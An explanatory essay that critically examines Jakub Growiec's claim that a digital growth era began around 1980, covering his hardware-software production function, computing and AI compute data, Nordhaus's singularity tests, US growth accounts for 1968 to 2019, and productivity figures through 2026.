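# Jakub Growiec on the digital era as a new regime of economic growth, and the evidence for it

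## The claim that a new era of growth began around 1980

For most of history output per person barely rose, and it began to climb steadily only with the Industrial Revolution, around 1800. Jakub Growiec, a professor at SGH Warsaw School of Economics who has also worked as an adviser at Poland's central bank, argues that another, comparable break came around 1980, when machines started to take over information processing and the digital era began. In his view, though, world output will accelerate only if automation becomes full, so that no essential task in the economy still needs a person.

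The two parts have to stay separate because productivity growth has not taken off since 1980. In an interview about a year before his main book came out, Growiec agreed that digital technology was not yet visible in the productivity figures (Obserwator Finansowy, *The complexity of civilisation is a sign of development*). *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) still calls the economic effects of AI disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding. For him, a new era therefore means a change in the inputs that expand and the inputs that run short, not simply a period of faster growth.

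Growiec first compared the digital era with the hunter-gatherer, agricultural and industrial eras in *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth* (2018), and formalized the comparison in *The Hardware-Software Model* (2019). He then published a book, *Accelerating Economic Growth* (2022), and an article on the Digital Revolution, *Industry 4.0?* (2023). Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka give the fullest statement of the claim in *Hardware and Software* (2024), a working paper for the Brookings Institution.

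### Physical action and instructions

Growiec starts from physics. Producing anything takes a physical action, which needs energy, and a set of instructions for the action, which is information. Hardware, in his sense, is everything that performs the action: human muscle, machines, computers, robots. Software is everything that supplies the instructions: human cognitive work and digital software, AI included. Growiec and colleagues put this into a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from given inputs:

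Y = F(X, S) = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

Y is output, X is hardware and S is software. F is the rule that combines them; output rises with either input and falls to zero if one is missing. The remaining symbols are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Can it grow without limit? |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of workers | not per head, by definition |
| ζ | physical labour per worker, in units of machine work | no |
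| K | physical capital, from simple machines to computers | yes |
| χ | share of compute (programmable hardware) in K | no, at most 1 |
| A | technological knowledge, the stock of known instructions | yes |
| h | average human skill | no |
| ψ | algorithmic skill, or how well digital software carries out the tasks in A | no, the best possible code sets a ceiling |

Human cognitive work is AhN and grows with the number of workers. Digital software is AψχK and grows with the stock of compute, because copying a program onto another machine costs almost nothing. A society can increase its number of computers per person but not its number of brains per person, and most of Growiec's predictions follow from this difference.

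Knowledge, A, multiplies only software, because a better method is information. A stronger or faster machine counts as more K. Growiec and colleagues argue that if ideas could raise the yield of hardware forever, energy efficiency would have to rise forever too, which is impossible under the laws of thermodynamics. They also leave raw materials, energy and data out of the formula, assuming that these stay cheap enough never to limit production. That is a strong assumption, since Growiec himself suggests in *Industry 4.0?* that energy may be the next input to run short.

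When a man digs a trench, standard growth theory counts him as labour and his shovel as capital. Growiec instead counts the man's muscles and the shovel as hardware, and his judgement of where and how deep to dig as software. An excavator's engine replaces the muscles, but its operator must still judge where and how deep to dig, and can now move far more earth. Growiec calls this replacement of human physical labour by machines mechanization. He uses automation to mean the replacement of human cognitive work by digital software. His everyday example is Microsoft Excel, which does sums that a clerk used to do but leaves people to run the firm's finances.

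Given this distinction, Growiec and colleagues call it false comfort that new jobs have always appeared when machines destroyed old ones. The Industrial Revolution showed that demand for cognitive work grows when machines take over physical work, but we can't infer from it what happens when machines take over cognitive work as well.

### Which input runs short

How much a scarce input can hold back an economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is defined as the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one per cent. If the elasticity is below 1, economists call the inputs gross complements, and the scarce one limits output and draws a growing share of income. If it is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and the abundant input can take over from the scarce one.

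Growiec treats hardware and software as gross complements. For example, if the elasticity of substitution between them is one half and they have equal weight, output is Y = 2XS/(X + S), where X is hardware and S is software. One unit of each produces one unit of output, and if each input is paid its marginal product, each receives half the income. If software then increases tenfold while hardware stays fixed, output rises only to about 1.8 and hardware's share of income rises to 91 per cent, and adding still more software cannot raise output above 2.

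Within hardware and within software, by contrast, the formula adds people and machines together, which makes them perfect substitutes. Few would object to this for physical work. The dispute is over cognitive work, where adding them assumes that digital software can do every essential task. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline excludes tasks for which a person is indispensable. An example Growiec gave to Obserwator Finansowy shows what happens when some tasks still need a person. In a ten-stage production process where machines have taken over the first few stages, people at the remaining stages still set the pace. If each stage takes an hour, cutting nine of them to nothing makes the process only ten times faster, whereas automating the tenth as well removes the human limit altogether.

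In *Industry 4.0?* Growiec therefore replaces the sum of human cognitive work and digital software with a more general function of the two. The elasticity of substitution between them is above 1 under full automation and below 1 under partial automation, where some essential tasks always need a person. Growiec can use the production function to work out the consequences of each case, but to judge which to expect he has to rely on arguments about what AI will be able to do.

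### Four stages of development

In the pre-industrial economy, nearly all output came from farming. There were no engines or digital software, so hardware consisted of muscle and a roughly fixed amount of land. Knowledge could improve, but with hardware fixed, it could raise output only up to a limit, as in the example with X held at one unit. Output per worker was therefore limited, and growth was mostly growth in population. A disproportionate share of income went to landowners and physical workers, who supplied the scarce hardware.

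Machines with their own source of energy removed that limit from about 1800. Capital per worker began to grow exponentially, and software, which still came entirely from human brains, became the scarce input. Long-run growth then depended on new knowledge that made cognitive work more productive, and capital grew along with it. At first machines replaced muscle, and owners of capital profited at the expense of physical workers, as Marx described. From the late nineteenth century, skilled cognitive work became scarce, and wages and the returns to education rose for generations.

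The digital stage begins when χ, the share of compute, rises significantly above zero and part of software starts to grow with machines instead of population. As long as automation is partial, human cognitive work stays scarce, and growth comes from knowledge and the accumulation of research equipment. If automation becomes full, software is no longer a constraint and compute becomes the bottleneck, so output grows at the same rate as compute. Income would pass first to the owners of digital software and later to the owners of compute and robots, while the share going to human work would fall towards zero.

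Growiec and colleagues write that income is already moving from human cognitive work to digital software, and they link this shift to falling labour shares and rising profits. That requires cognitive work and software to be gross substitutes today. But when they fit their function to American data, they make the two gross complements, in which case more digital software raises labour's share of income, as they note later in the paper. The falling labour share may have other causes, or the fitted function may be wrong. Either way, the fall is not clear evidence that the mechanism of the digital stage is at work.

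A fourth, post-digital stage is hypothetical. Once compute is the bottleneck, the reward for getting around it would be enormous, and research might produce a new kind of programmable hardware that is far more productive per unit. Growiec and colleagues mention quantum computing, fusion power and nanotechnology as candidates. In their model, they add a term ωM to hardware, where M is the amount of new hardware and ω is its productivity relative to existing capital, a number much larger than 1. Growth would then come from accumulating M. They do not work out who would receive the income, but by the logic of the earlier stages it would go to the owners of M for as long as hardware remained scarce.

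### Why AI does not get a revolution of its own

Economic historians usually count four industrial revolutions, according to *Fourth industrial revolution and productivity growth* (2021), which adds that economists have done little to formalize the idea. Growiec takes the list from the economist Robert Gordon and from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, and reduces it to two. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who write on the economics of digital technology, had already made a similar division in 2014.

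| Usual number | Years | Main technologies | Growiec's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1770–1840 | steam engine, railway, mechanical loom | Industrial Revolution, first wave |
| 2.0 | 1870–1920 | electricity, internal combustion engine, telephone | Industrial Revolution, second wave |
| 3.0 | from 1960 (Growiec now: from 1980) | digital computer, internet, mobile phone | Digital Revolution, first wave |
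| 4.0 | from about 2010 | AI, cloud computing, connected devices | Digital Revolution, second wave |

Steam engines and electric motors extended what people could do physically, while computers extend what people can work out. Information technologies also spread through an economy differently from engines, because any number of users can run the same instructions at once. On this reading, AI gives instructions to programmable machines, as earlier digital software did, but across far more tasks, including ones nobody could write down as rules. Growiec and colleagues compare AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which brought mechanical power to places steam had never reached without changing what that power was for.

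The grouping is sensible, but some technologies don't fit it neatly. The telephone transmits information but is classed as industrial. The Jacquard loom of 1804 was programmed with punched cards, although it belongs to the first wave of the Industrial Revolution; Growiec treats it as a forerunner. The date is also partly a matter of choice. Engineers built digital computers just after the Second World War, and in the table in *Industry 4.0?* the third wave still starts in 1960. By the time of his lecture slides, *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth* (2025), Growiec had moved it to 1980. The case for the later date is that personal computers then began to enter firms and households, and several ratios economists had long thought stable, including the labour share, began to drift. The timing of these trends fits the later date but does not show that computers caused them.

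Growiec's own definitions raise a more serious doubt. In the same slides, he names human cognitive work as the scarce input both in the industrial economy and in a digital economy with partial automation. Growing knowledge also remains part of the engine of growth under partial automation, though research equipment joins it. The bottleneck and the engine both change only under full automation. If a growth regime is a long period in which the inputs that drive and limit growth stay the same, then 1980 marks the arrival of a technology that could end the industrial regime. The break itself would come with AI able to do every essential task, so the term "second wave" understates AI's importance.

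### What five revolutions can support

Growiec places the new era in a much longer history of five technological revolutions, which alternate between information and energy in what he calls a great pendulum. They are the Cognitive Revolution about 70,000 years ago, the Agricultural about 10,000 years ago, the Scientific around 1550, then the Industrial and the Digital. He argues that each one relieved a shortage left by the one before. Machines made energy plentiful and information relatively scarce, and computers are now relieving that scarcity.

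The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on four completed cases, chosen by someone who already had the two categories in mind. The number of cases has also changed. The 2018 paper has only three earlier eras and doesn't treat the Scientific Revolution as a separate one, and without it, one energy revolution would directly follow another. The claim that matters most for the forecast, that a new era brings faster growth, has even less support, because there are only two transitions among three earlier eras.

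Scarcity also does not explain the timing of technological revolutions. Farming societies lived with a shortage of hardware for thousands of years before anyone built a useful steam engine, but the Digital Revolution came less than two centuries after the Industrial Revolution. A shortage creates demand for a breakthrough but does not guarantee one. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that their framework describes the trends that follow a technological revolution, not its causes, though they speculate that an imbalance between hardware and software makes a revolution especially wanted. We therefore cannot infer from this history whether full automation will arrive, or whether a post-digital stage would follow it.

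The claim that a new era has begun is also hard to falsify. Growiec's 2022 book gives successive eras their own measures of development, including population, scientific knowledge, GDP and, for the digital era, useful data. Unchanged GDP growth would therefore not count against the claim, since the digital era's progress would be measured in data. But Growiec's forecast is about GDP, and he told Obserwator Finansowy that rapid digital growth might not translate one for one into GDP, which is based largely on physical production. A better test would track hardware and software through the Industrial Revolution to see whether the shortage shifted from one to the other when the theory implies it did. Growiec and colleagues' data begin in 1968, and they list such longer series as future work.

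## How fast computing, storage and communication have grown

Growiec has no data on hardware and software for earlier centuries, so he points to how fast digital technology has grown as a sign that something has changed. His main source is Hilbert and López's (2011) *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, an inventory of sixty technologies, from books and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones. They multiplied the number of devices of each kind by the capacity of one device. Between 1986 and 2007, general-purpose computing capacity per person grew by 58 per cent a year, two-way telecommunication by 28 per cent and stored information by 23 per cent. Totals grew only slightly faster. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by…*, gives 61 per cent for computing and 25.5 per cent for storage.

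The computing figure measures what installed hardware could do if every machine ran all the time. Hilbert and López estimated that people used only 6 to 9 per cent of that capacity. The storage figure likewise assumes that every disk and tape is full, but the telecommunication figure counts only the traffic people sent and received. The computing figure also covers only machines that people direct themselves, such as personal computers, game consoles and pocket calculators. It leaves out chips built for a single task, including the graphics processors on which most AI now runs. In the sample of such chips that Hilbert and López examined, capacity grew faster, at 83 per cent a year.

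Growiec and colleagues cite the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who writes in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that the cost of a standard computation, adjusted for inflation, fell by 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. The cost can't have fallen that fast, because it would have ended up about 10²⁴ times lower, and the whole scale of Nordhaus's own chart spans only sixteen powers of ten. More likely, the amount of computing a dollar buys rose by 53 per cent a year, which means that the cost fell by about 35 per cent a year.

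Growiec and colleagues also cite *Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016), which reports that the share of information in digital form rose from under 1 per cent in the mid-1980s to over 99 per cent three decades later. This must refer to stored information, because a fifth of telecommunication was already digital in 1986 and most broadcasting was still analogue in 2007. Growiec and colleagues take the figure as a sign that information processing has become separate from the human brain. But in 1986 video cassettes held most stored information and paper held a third of one per cent, so the change was largely a move from tape to disk and gives little evidence about software in Growiec's sense.

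For AI, they cite two series that are now a few years old. Ho and colleagues found that since 2012 the compute a language model needs for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used to train such models had doubled about every six months. Together, these rates imply an elevenfold gain each year. However, both series describe individual models. A company can train a bigger model by using more of its existing chips, so the world's stock of compute need not grow nearly as fast.

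| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing, per person | 1986–2007 | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Computing per dollar | 1940–2014 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| Telecommunication, per person | 1986–2007 | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Stored information, per person | 1986–2007 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| World output, for comparison | typical recent rate | 3% | 23 years |

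Digital technology has clearly grown far faster than the economy. The series are much weaker evidence for a break around 1980, because Hilbert and López's inventory starts in 1986, with no earlier data for comparison, and the rapid cost decline in Nordhaus's data starts around 1940.

### The rate that Growiec calls Moore's Law

The choice among these rates matters because Growiec and colleagues expect output eventually to grow as fast as compute. They put the growth of compute at 20–30 per cent a year, call this Moore's Law, and cite Hilbert and López. But Hilbert and López give a rate of 58 per cent for computing. Their series closest to 20–30 per cent measure telecommunication and stored information, not compute. The range is also below Moore's law in the usual sense, which Hilbert and López describe in a note as a doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years, or 41 per cent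 a year.

The lower range makes the forecast more cautious. Output would double in about three years at 25 per cent annual growth, and in a year and a half at 58 per cent. Still, the forecast depends on the growth of compute, so it should start from a measure of compute.

It's also uncertain whether any of these rates can last. Hilbert splits the 61 per cent growth in total computing capacity into 8 per cent from more machines and 49 per cent from better ones (1.08 × 1.49 ≈ 1.61). Growiec counts a better machine as more hardware, so he treats all of this growth as capital accumulation. Efficiency cannot keep rising forever, and Growiec and colleagues note that physical constraints have already slowed the shrinking of chips. If machines stopped improving, compute could grow only as fast as the economy built and powered more of them. Their forecast of rapid long-run growth therefore depends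 on a boom in machine building to replace the improvements that produced most of the past growth.

### AI computing in 2024 and 2025

AI shows signs of such a boom. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated American AI production from the electricity use of data centres. They converted the electricity into hours of chip time, priced those hours at rental rates, and then adjusted for the improving quality of what the chips produce.

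| United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | $90 billion (+145%) | $219 billion (+142%) |
| Raw AI computing capacity | +212% | +214% |
| Quality-adjusted AI output | +2,290% | +2,271% |

To convert raw capacity into quality-adjusted output, Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies use half their compute to train and develop models and half to run them. They estimate that the price of running a model of given ability falls by about 94 per cent a year, so a dollar buys sixteen times as much, and that better algorithms roughly triple what a unit of training compute achieves. Most of the rise in the last row therefore depends on their use of benchmark scores to measure ability. They acknowledge that a higher score need not be worth more money to anyone.

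As a check, they used worldwide chip sales collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. On that basis, global spending on AI compute grew by 291 per cent in 2024 and 166 per cent in 2025. Neither estimate extends the 58 per cent series, because both cover only AI chips and that series covered general-purpose computers of every kind.

The source of growth has changed too, with companies now getting more compute mostly by spending more. In 2025 American AI capacity rose to 3.1 times its 2024 level, while spending rose to 2.4 times. Cheaper computing accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.3. Companies cannot keep that up for long. If spending kept growing at the 2025 rate, it would reach about $18 trillion in 2030, more than half of what the American economy produces now.

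### Why soaring volume may not move the economy

Even if compute keeps growing quickly, its effect on total output depends on how much people spend on it. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and services, including $2 of computing. In one year the volume of computing rises by 58 per cent and its price falls by 35 per cent, roughly the rates measured above. Spending on computing is then 2 × 1.58 × 0.65 ≈ $2.05. If the other $98 of output grows by 3 per cent at constant prices, to $100.94, computing's share of the economy is still 2 per cent.

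National accounts weight the growth of each sector by its share of spending. With 2 per cent of spending and 58 per cent annual growth, computing adds about 1.2 percentage points to real growth, so the economy grows by 4.1 per cent instead of 3. As long as the share stays at 2 per cent, another decade of 58 per cent growth in computing adds the same 1.2 points each year, and the economy's growth does not accelerate. For the whole economy to grow by 20 per cent a year, computing would need to be about 31 per cent of spending. This calculation assumes that people buy computing for its own sake. When firms buy it as an input, it raises GDP only as far as it helps them make more or better final products.

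AI is an extreme case of the same effect. Korinek and McKelvey calculate an "AI GDP", which is what the AI sector produces minus what it buys from the rest of the economy. In each year's prices, it rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025. At 2023 prices, the 2025 figure would be $31 trillion, about the size of the American economy. No one earned close to that amount, because prices fell almost as fast as volume grew. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that even if all the gains in quality had passed into final goods, those gains would have added at most 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025.

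They think AI could eventually escape this pattern. Faster chips made workers more productive, but the benefits were limited by what people could do with them. If AI can replace the workers, buyers will compare its price with a wage rather than the price of last year's model. Its price might then stop falling so fast, and growth in volume would turn into growth in value. This is plausible, but it assumes, as Growiec's forecast does, that AI can do the work without people.

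### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs that information technology was already taking over the economy. He defines an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. Growiec's forecast of 20–30 per cent would qualify, although Growiec reserves the term for a further acceleration. Nordhaus's article was published in a journal in 2021, but the results here are from the 2017 version, whose data end around 2015.

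His criterion is the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else that production needs, such as labour, energy and materials. Above 1, information capital (computers, software and the like) comes to dominate production and growth speeds up; below 1, further progress in computing eventually stops mattering. Nordhaus derived six tests from this for the United States:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
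|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | elasticity close to 1 | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | ratio falling slowly since 1960 | negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | share rising, though not for computers themselves lately | positive |
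| Official figures hide a boom | no broad surge in industries that use information technology | negative |

Even the two positive results imply that the singularity is about a century away. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income reaches 80 per cent, which would happen around 2100 if the trend since 2000 continued. That date is sensitive to the assumption that technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, because faster progress would change both the threshold and the path to it. Nordhaus also doubts that computers caused the rise in capital's share.

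Nordhaus also tested the demand side, using 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. The sectors that were improving fastest, and so getting cheaper fastest, took a slightly smaller share of spending over time, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Their share would have to grow for them to come to dominate the economy. The share spent on information technology did rise, but he found no consistent evidence that falling prices were the reason.

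Productivity is the most awkward test for Growiec. He and his colleagues write that computers now show up even in the productivity statistics, but on the same page they list slower productivity growth among the trends of the digital era. They can attribute the slowdown to partial automation, but then the growth of computing since the 1980s is not itself a sign that the economy has started to accelerate.

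Nordhaus and Growiec divide the inputs to production differently. Nordhaus separates information capital from inputs that are fixed or grow slowly, whereas Growiec counts computers and robots as hardware, which society can keep accumulating. Growiec's forecast is therefore compatible with his assumption that hardware and software are gross complements, although that assumption at first seems to rule it out by Nordhaus's criterion. The forecast requires digital software to replace human cognitive work, but it doesn't require information to replace physical inputs. Nordhaus's first test measures how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, so it doesn't measure whether software can replace human thinking.

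Nordhaus's century-long projections do not refute Growiec. They extend past trends on the assumption that machines will remain about as good a substitute for people as they were before 2015, while Growiec expects AI to change that. Nordhaus writes that a singularity would require AI to take on all human activities, including laying hands on patients and reading bedtime stories to children. Growiec's full automation requires less, since AI would have to take on only the tasks essential to production.

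## What the US accounts for 1968–2019 show

Statistical offices count workers and machines, but none separates them into hardware and software in Growiec's sense. Workers use both muscle and judgement, and machines may contain both moving parts and code. Growiec and colleagues therefore built their own series for the United States from 1968 to 2019, which they call a first attempt, to find out how much hardware and software each contributed to growth. They conclude that human cognitive work contributed most, followed by digital software. That ranking depends heavily on the rate of technological progress they assumed.

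### Measuring the four inputs

For labour, they used O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks and tools of almost 1,000 occupations. They chose seven indicators of manual work, such as operating vehicles, repetitive motions and manual dexterity, scored each from 0 to 100, and took the average as an occupation's manual share. The rest counts as cognitive, so if an occupation averages 40, then 40% of each hour worked in it counts as physical labour and 60% as cognitive work. They applied these shares to hours worked in more than 450 occupations, using data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of the US labour force.

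On this measure, cognitive work made up 64 per cent of labour in 2019, only 6 percentage points more than in 1968. Growiec and colleagues call the estimate conservative. They scored each occupation at a single date, so the share changes only when people move between occupations. A secretary with a typewriter in 1968 gets the same score as one with a computer in 2019. They describe the growth of cognitive work as accumulation of human capital, but the series does not measure education or skill.

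For capital, they used investment data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. They counted structures entirely as hardware and intellectual property entirely as digital software. They split investment in the remaining 25 kinds of equipment according to how manual the users' jobs are. For instance, if the jobs of a machine's users are 70 per cent manual, 70 per cent of the investment in it counts as physical capital and 30 per cent as digital software. They then calculated each year's stocks by subtracting depreciation from the previous year's stocks and adding new investment. Depreciation ranges from 2.6 per cent a year for structures to 31.5 per cent for computers.

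| Input | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | hours × manual share | 0.8% |
| Cognitive work | hours × cognitive share × assumed technology | 2.8% |
| Physical capital | structures and part of equipment | 2.8% |
| Digital software | (intellectual property and the rest of equipment) × assumed technology | 4.8% |

The capital split is the weakest part of the data. Growiec and colleagues call the rule for equipment tentative and admit that people in cognitive jobs don't always use smart devices and manual workers don't always use simple tools. Under this rule, a photocopier in a law office is mostly digital software. The results also look odd. Digital software was 48 per cent of American capital in 2019 and already about 43 per cent in 1968, twelve years before Growiec's digital era began, when in his theory it should have been close to zero.

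Intellectual property is also a much wider category than software, including research and development, films, books and music, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). From 2019 to 2024, research and development added about 0.7 percentage points a year to the growth of business capital, compared with 0.9 points from software of all kinds. Growiec's theory counts the results of research as technological knowledge, which the accounts already add separately, so some of them are probably counted twice.

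Computers have the opposite problem, because they are hardware in the theory but the equipment rule counts most of an accountant's computer as digital software. The accounts therefore contain no series for compute, the input whose growth matters most for Growiec's forecast.

### Choosing the production function

To get from growth rates to contributions, Growiec and colleagues needed to know how much each input matters, and for that they used a nested version of the production function. It no longer simply adds people and machines together within hardware and within software:

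Y = Y₀ [α(X/X₀)^θ + (1 − α)(S/S₀)^θ]^(1/θ)

The zeros mark averages over the period. The weight α is hardware's share of income at those averages, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − θ). Formulas of the same form combine people and machines into X and into S.

Nobody had estimated such a function before, so they chose parameters that roughly reproduce three averages: GDP growth of 2.7 per cent a year, a labour share of 61 per cent, and hourly pay about 10 per cent higher for cognitive than for manual work. They also excluded values that made the labour share or the pay gap vary implausibly.

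Their choice gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between hardware and software, somewhat above the usual estimate of 0.6 for capital and labour. Physical labour and machines are perfect substitutes, while cognitive work and digital software are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.36. At the average point, 56 per cent of income goes to software, and 71 per cent of that goes to cognitive work.

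Three averages can't determine seven parameters, even with some implausible values excluded. The 0.36 is therefore only one of the values that fit, and it doesn't measure how easily computers have replaced thinking. The fit is also loose in places. For example, the pay gap is 17 per cent in the model and 10 per cent in the data.

A bigger difficulty is that such a low elasticity implies a rising labour share, but the actual share has fallen. If each series had grown at its average rate throughout, these parameters imply that digital software's share of software income would have fallen from about a half in 1968 to a seventh in 2019, and labour's share of all income would have risen from about 53 to 62 per cent. By the end of 2025 workers in nonfarm business received 53.8 per cent of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity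 and Costs* (2026).

### Where the 2.71 points come from

An input's contribution to growth is its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. Cognitive work has a share of 0.56 × 0.71, or about 0.40, and a growth rate of 2.8%, so it contributes about 1.1 percentage points. The first column below shows the published results. The second uses the same numbers but lists the assumed technology on its own line, and the third comes from a check in which the tasks within each job change over time.

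| Points of annual GDP growth | Published baseline | Baseline, technology separate | Changing job tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | 1.13 | 0.53 | 1.14 |
| Digital software | 0.75 | 0.51 | 1.28 |
| Physical capital | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Physical labour | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Assumed technology | inside the first two | 0.84 | inside the first two |
| Residual | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
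| GDP growth | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.71 |

Economists normally measure technology as total factor productivity, the growth left over after counting capital and labour. Growiec and colleagues instead assume that technological knowledge grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and they multiply both cognitive work and digital software by that knowledge. Those two inputs have a combined weight of 0.56, so the assumption accounts for 0.56 × 1.5 = 0.84 of the 2.71 percentage points of annual growth, almost a third.

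The tiny residual confirms nothing, because the parameters, including the 1.5 per cent, were chosen to match GDP growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts total factor productivity growth in private nonfarm business at 0.9 per cent a year for 1987–2025. The years and coverage differ, but the similar size suggests that the accounts mostly reassign the usual residual to software.

Without the assumed technology, physical capital contributes more than either cognitive work or digital software, and software grows only slightly faster than hardware, at 2.0 per cent a year compared with 1.8. The published rate for software is 3.5 per cent, which includes the assumed 1.5 per cent. The ranking of contributors also changed somewhat between drafts. The abstract of an earlier version, Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2023), *Hardware and Software over the Course of Long-Run Growth*, names only digital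 software as a key contributor, while the 2024 paper puts human capital first.

### What happens when jobs change

The check with changing tasks gives results more favorable to the theory. Growiec and colleagues took survey data from four dates, which the economist Alexandra Spitz-Oener had used to show how work changed within West German occupations from the 1970s on. They estimated the other years by drawing straight lines between and beyond those dates, and assumed that American jobs had changed in the same way.

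The cognitive share of labour now rises by 29 points instead of 6, and the share of digital software in capital by 34 points instead of 5. Digital software contributes 1.28 points and becomes the largest source of growth. Total physical labour shrinks, so its contribution turns negative. The technology growth needed to match GDP growth falls from 1.5 to 0.7 per cent a year. Even without technology growth, software grows by 3.2 per cent a year, compared with 0.7 per cent for hardware.

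This version is more realistic about jobs, since office work changed between 1968 and 2019. But Growiec and colleagues describe it as an upper bound, because straight lines can't level off. It also adds no new information about software. The equipment rule uses the same job scores as the labour split, so when German workers report fewer manual tasks, American machines are counted as more digital.

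Growiec and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the elasticities hardly change, at 0.83 again for hardware and software and 0.39 for cognitive work and digital software. But they fitted both versions to the same kind of targets, which weakens this support. In another check, they used only the equipment found in the 100, 200 or 300 most manual and most cognitive jobs. The estimated stock of digital software was smaller, but its growth changed little except in the noisy 100-job version. This check varies which jobs count but still relies on the assumption that tools resemble the jobs of their users.

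Digital software may therefore have contributed between about 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year. Even the low figure would be a substantial part of American growth, but the category is so broad that much of this contribution may not have come from computers.

### The weak years after the mid-2000s

The timing of digital software's contribution to growth fits Growiec's account poorly. The contribution was largest in the 1970s, before his new era began, and again from the 1990s to the mid-2000s. It was smaller afterwards, when smartphones and cloud computing spread. The contribution of cognitive work stayed roughly steady. Automation, measured as the ratio of digital software to software as a whole, rose by 88 per cent over the full period and sped up after the early 2000s, just as digital software's contribution began to fade.

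Growiec and colleagues offer what they call a speculative hypothesis that these years were an interlude before a wave of AI-driven automation. Gordon and fellow economist Charles Jones give a gloomier explanation, known as secular stagnation, in which growth slows permanently as population growth declines and new ideas run out. On this view, the computer boom was a temporary exception. Data ending in 2019 can't show which explanation is right, because both are consistent with weak growth up to then.

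Part of the decline may need neither explanation. With an elasticity of 0.36, the limited supply of human thinking soon reduces the value of each addition of digital software. If digital software had grown at a steady 4.8 per cent a year, the chosen parameters alone would have reduced its contribution from about 1.4 points in 1968 to 0.4 in 2019. Partial automation should produce a drop of this kind, but the accounts aren't evidence for partial automation, because the elasticity was an input.

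The wider slowdown also appears in official figures that don't depend on Growiec's function. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.3 per cent a year in 2000–2007 to 0.6 per cent in 2007–2019. In *Beyond GDP*, Growiec attributed part of the slowdown to GDP itself, which leaves out the free apps, videos and games that people get in exchange for their attention and data. He also conceded that online distraction may make workers less productive. If missing output were the main reason for the slowdown, there might be no interlude to explain, but Nordhaus found no broad unmeasured boom.

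### Productivity since 2019

Growiec and colleagues wanted new data to test the interlude hypothesis, but in his May 2025 lecture Growiec still presented the same table, which ends in 2019. Official figures for private nonfarm business cover later years. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it also rises when workers get more equipment.

| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | Total factor productivity, growth per year |
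|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 alone | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 alone | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Productivity growth has recovered from the weak years, which counts against the idea that growth can only keep slowing, but it hasn't risen above its old norm. From the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, labour productivity in nonfarm business grew by 2.1 per cent a year, the same as its average since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

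Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the latest figure, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But over the whole year to that quarter it rose by 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Quarterly rates vary widely, and statisticians revise them. In *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, the annual rate was 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The rate for the fourth quarter of 2025 was first published as 2.8 per cent and had been revised to 1.6 per cent by August 2026.

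The economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that a boom is under way. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. On that measure, labour productivity had grown by only 0.2 per cent over a year. He expects AI to disappoint because people must check its output, and checking takes the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. In a study he cites, customer-support workers became 14 per cent more productive with an AI assistant, but in a trial from early 2025, experienced programmers became 19 per cent slower.

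In Growiec's terms, checking is an essential task that still needs a person, so Frey is describing partial automation. Frey's argument is persuasive for work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. But the programming result is a poor guide to late 2026, because AI systems have since become much better at long programming tasks.

### AI investment in the national accounts

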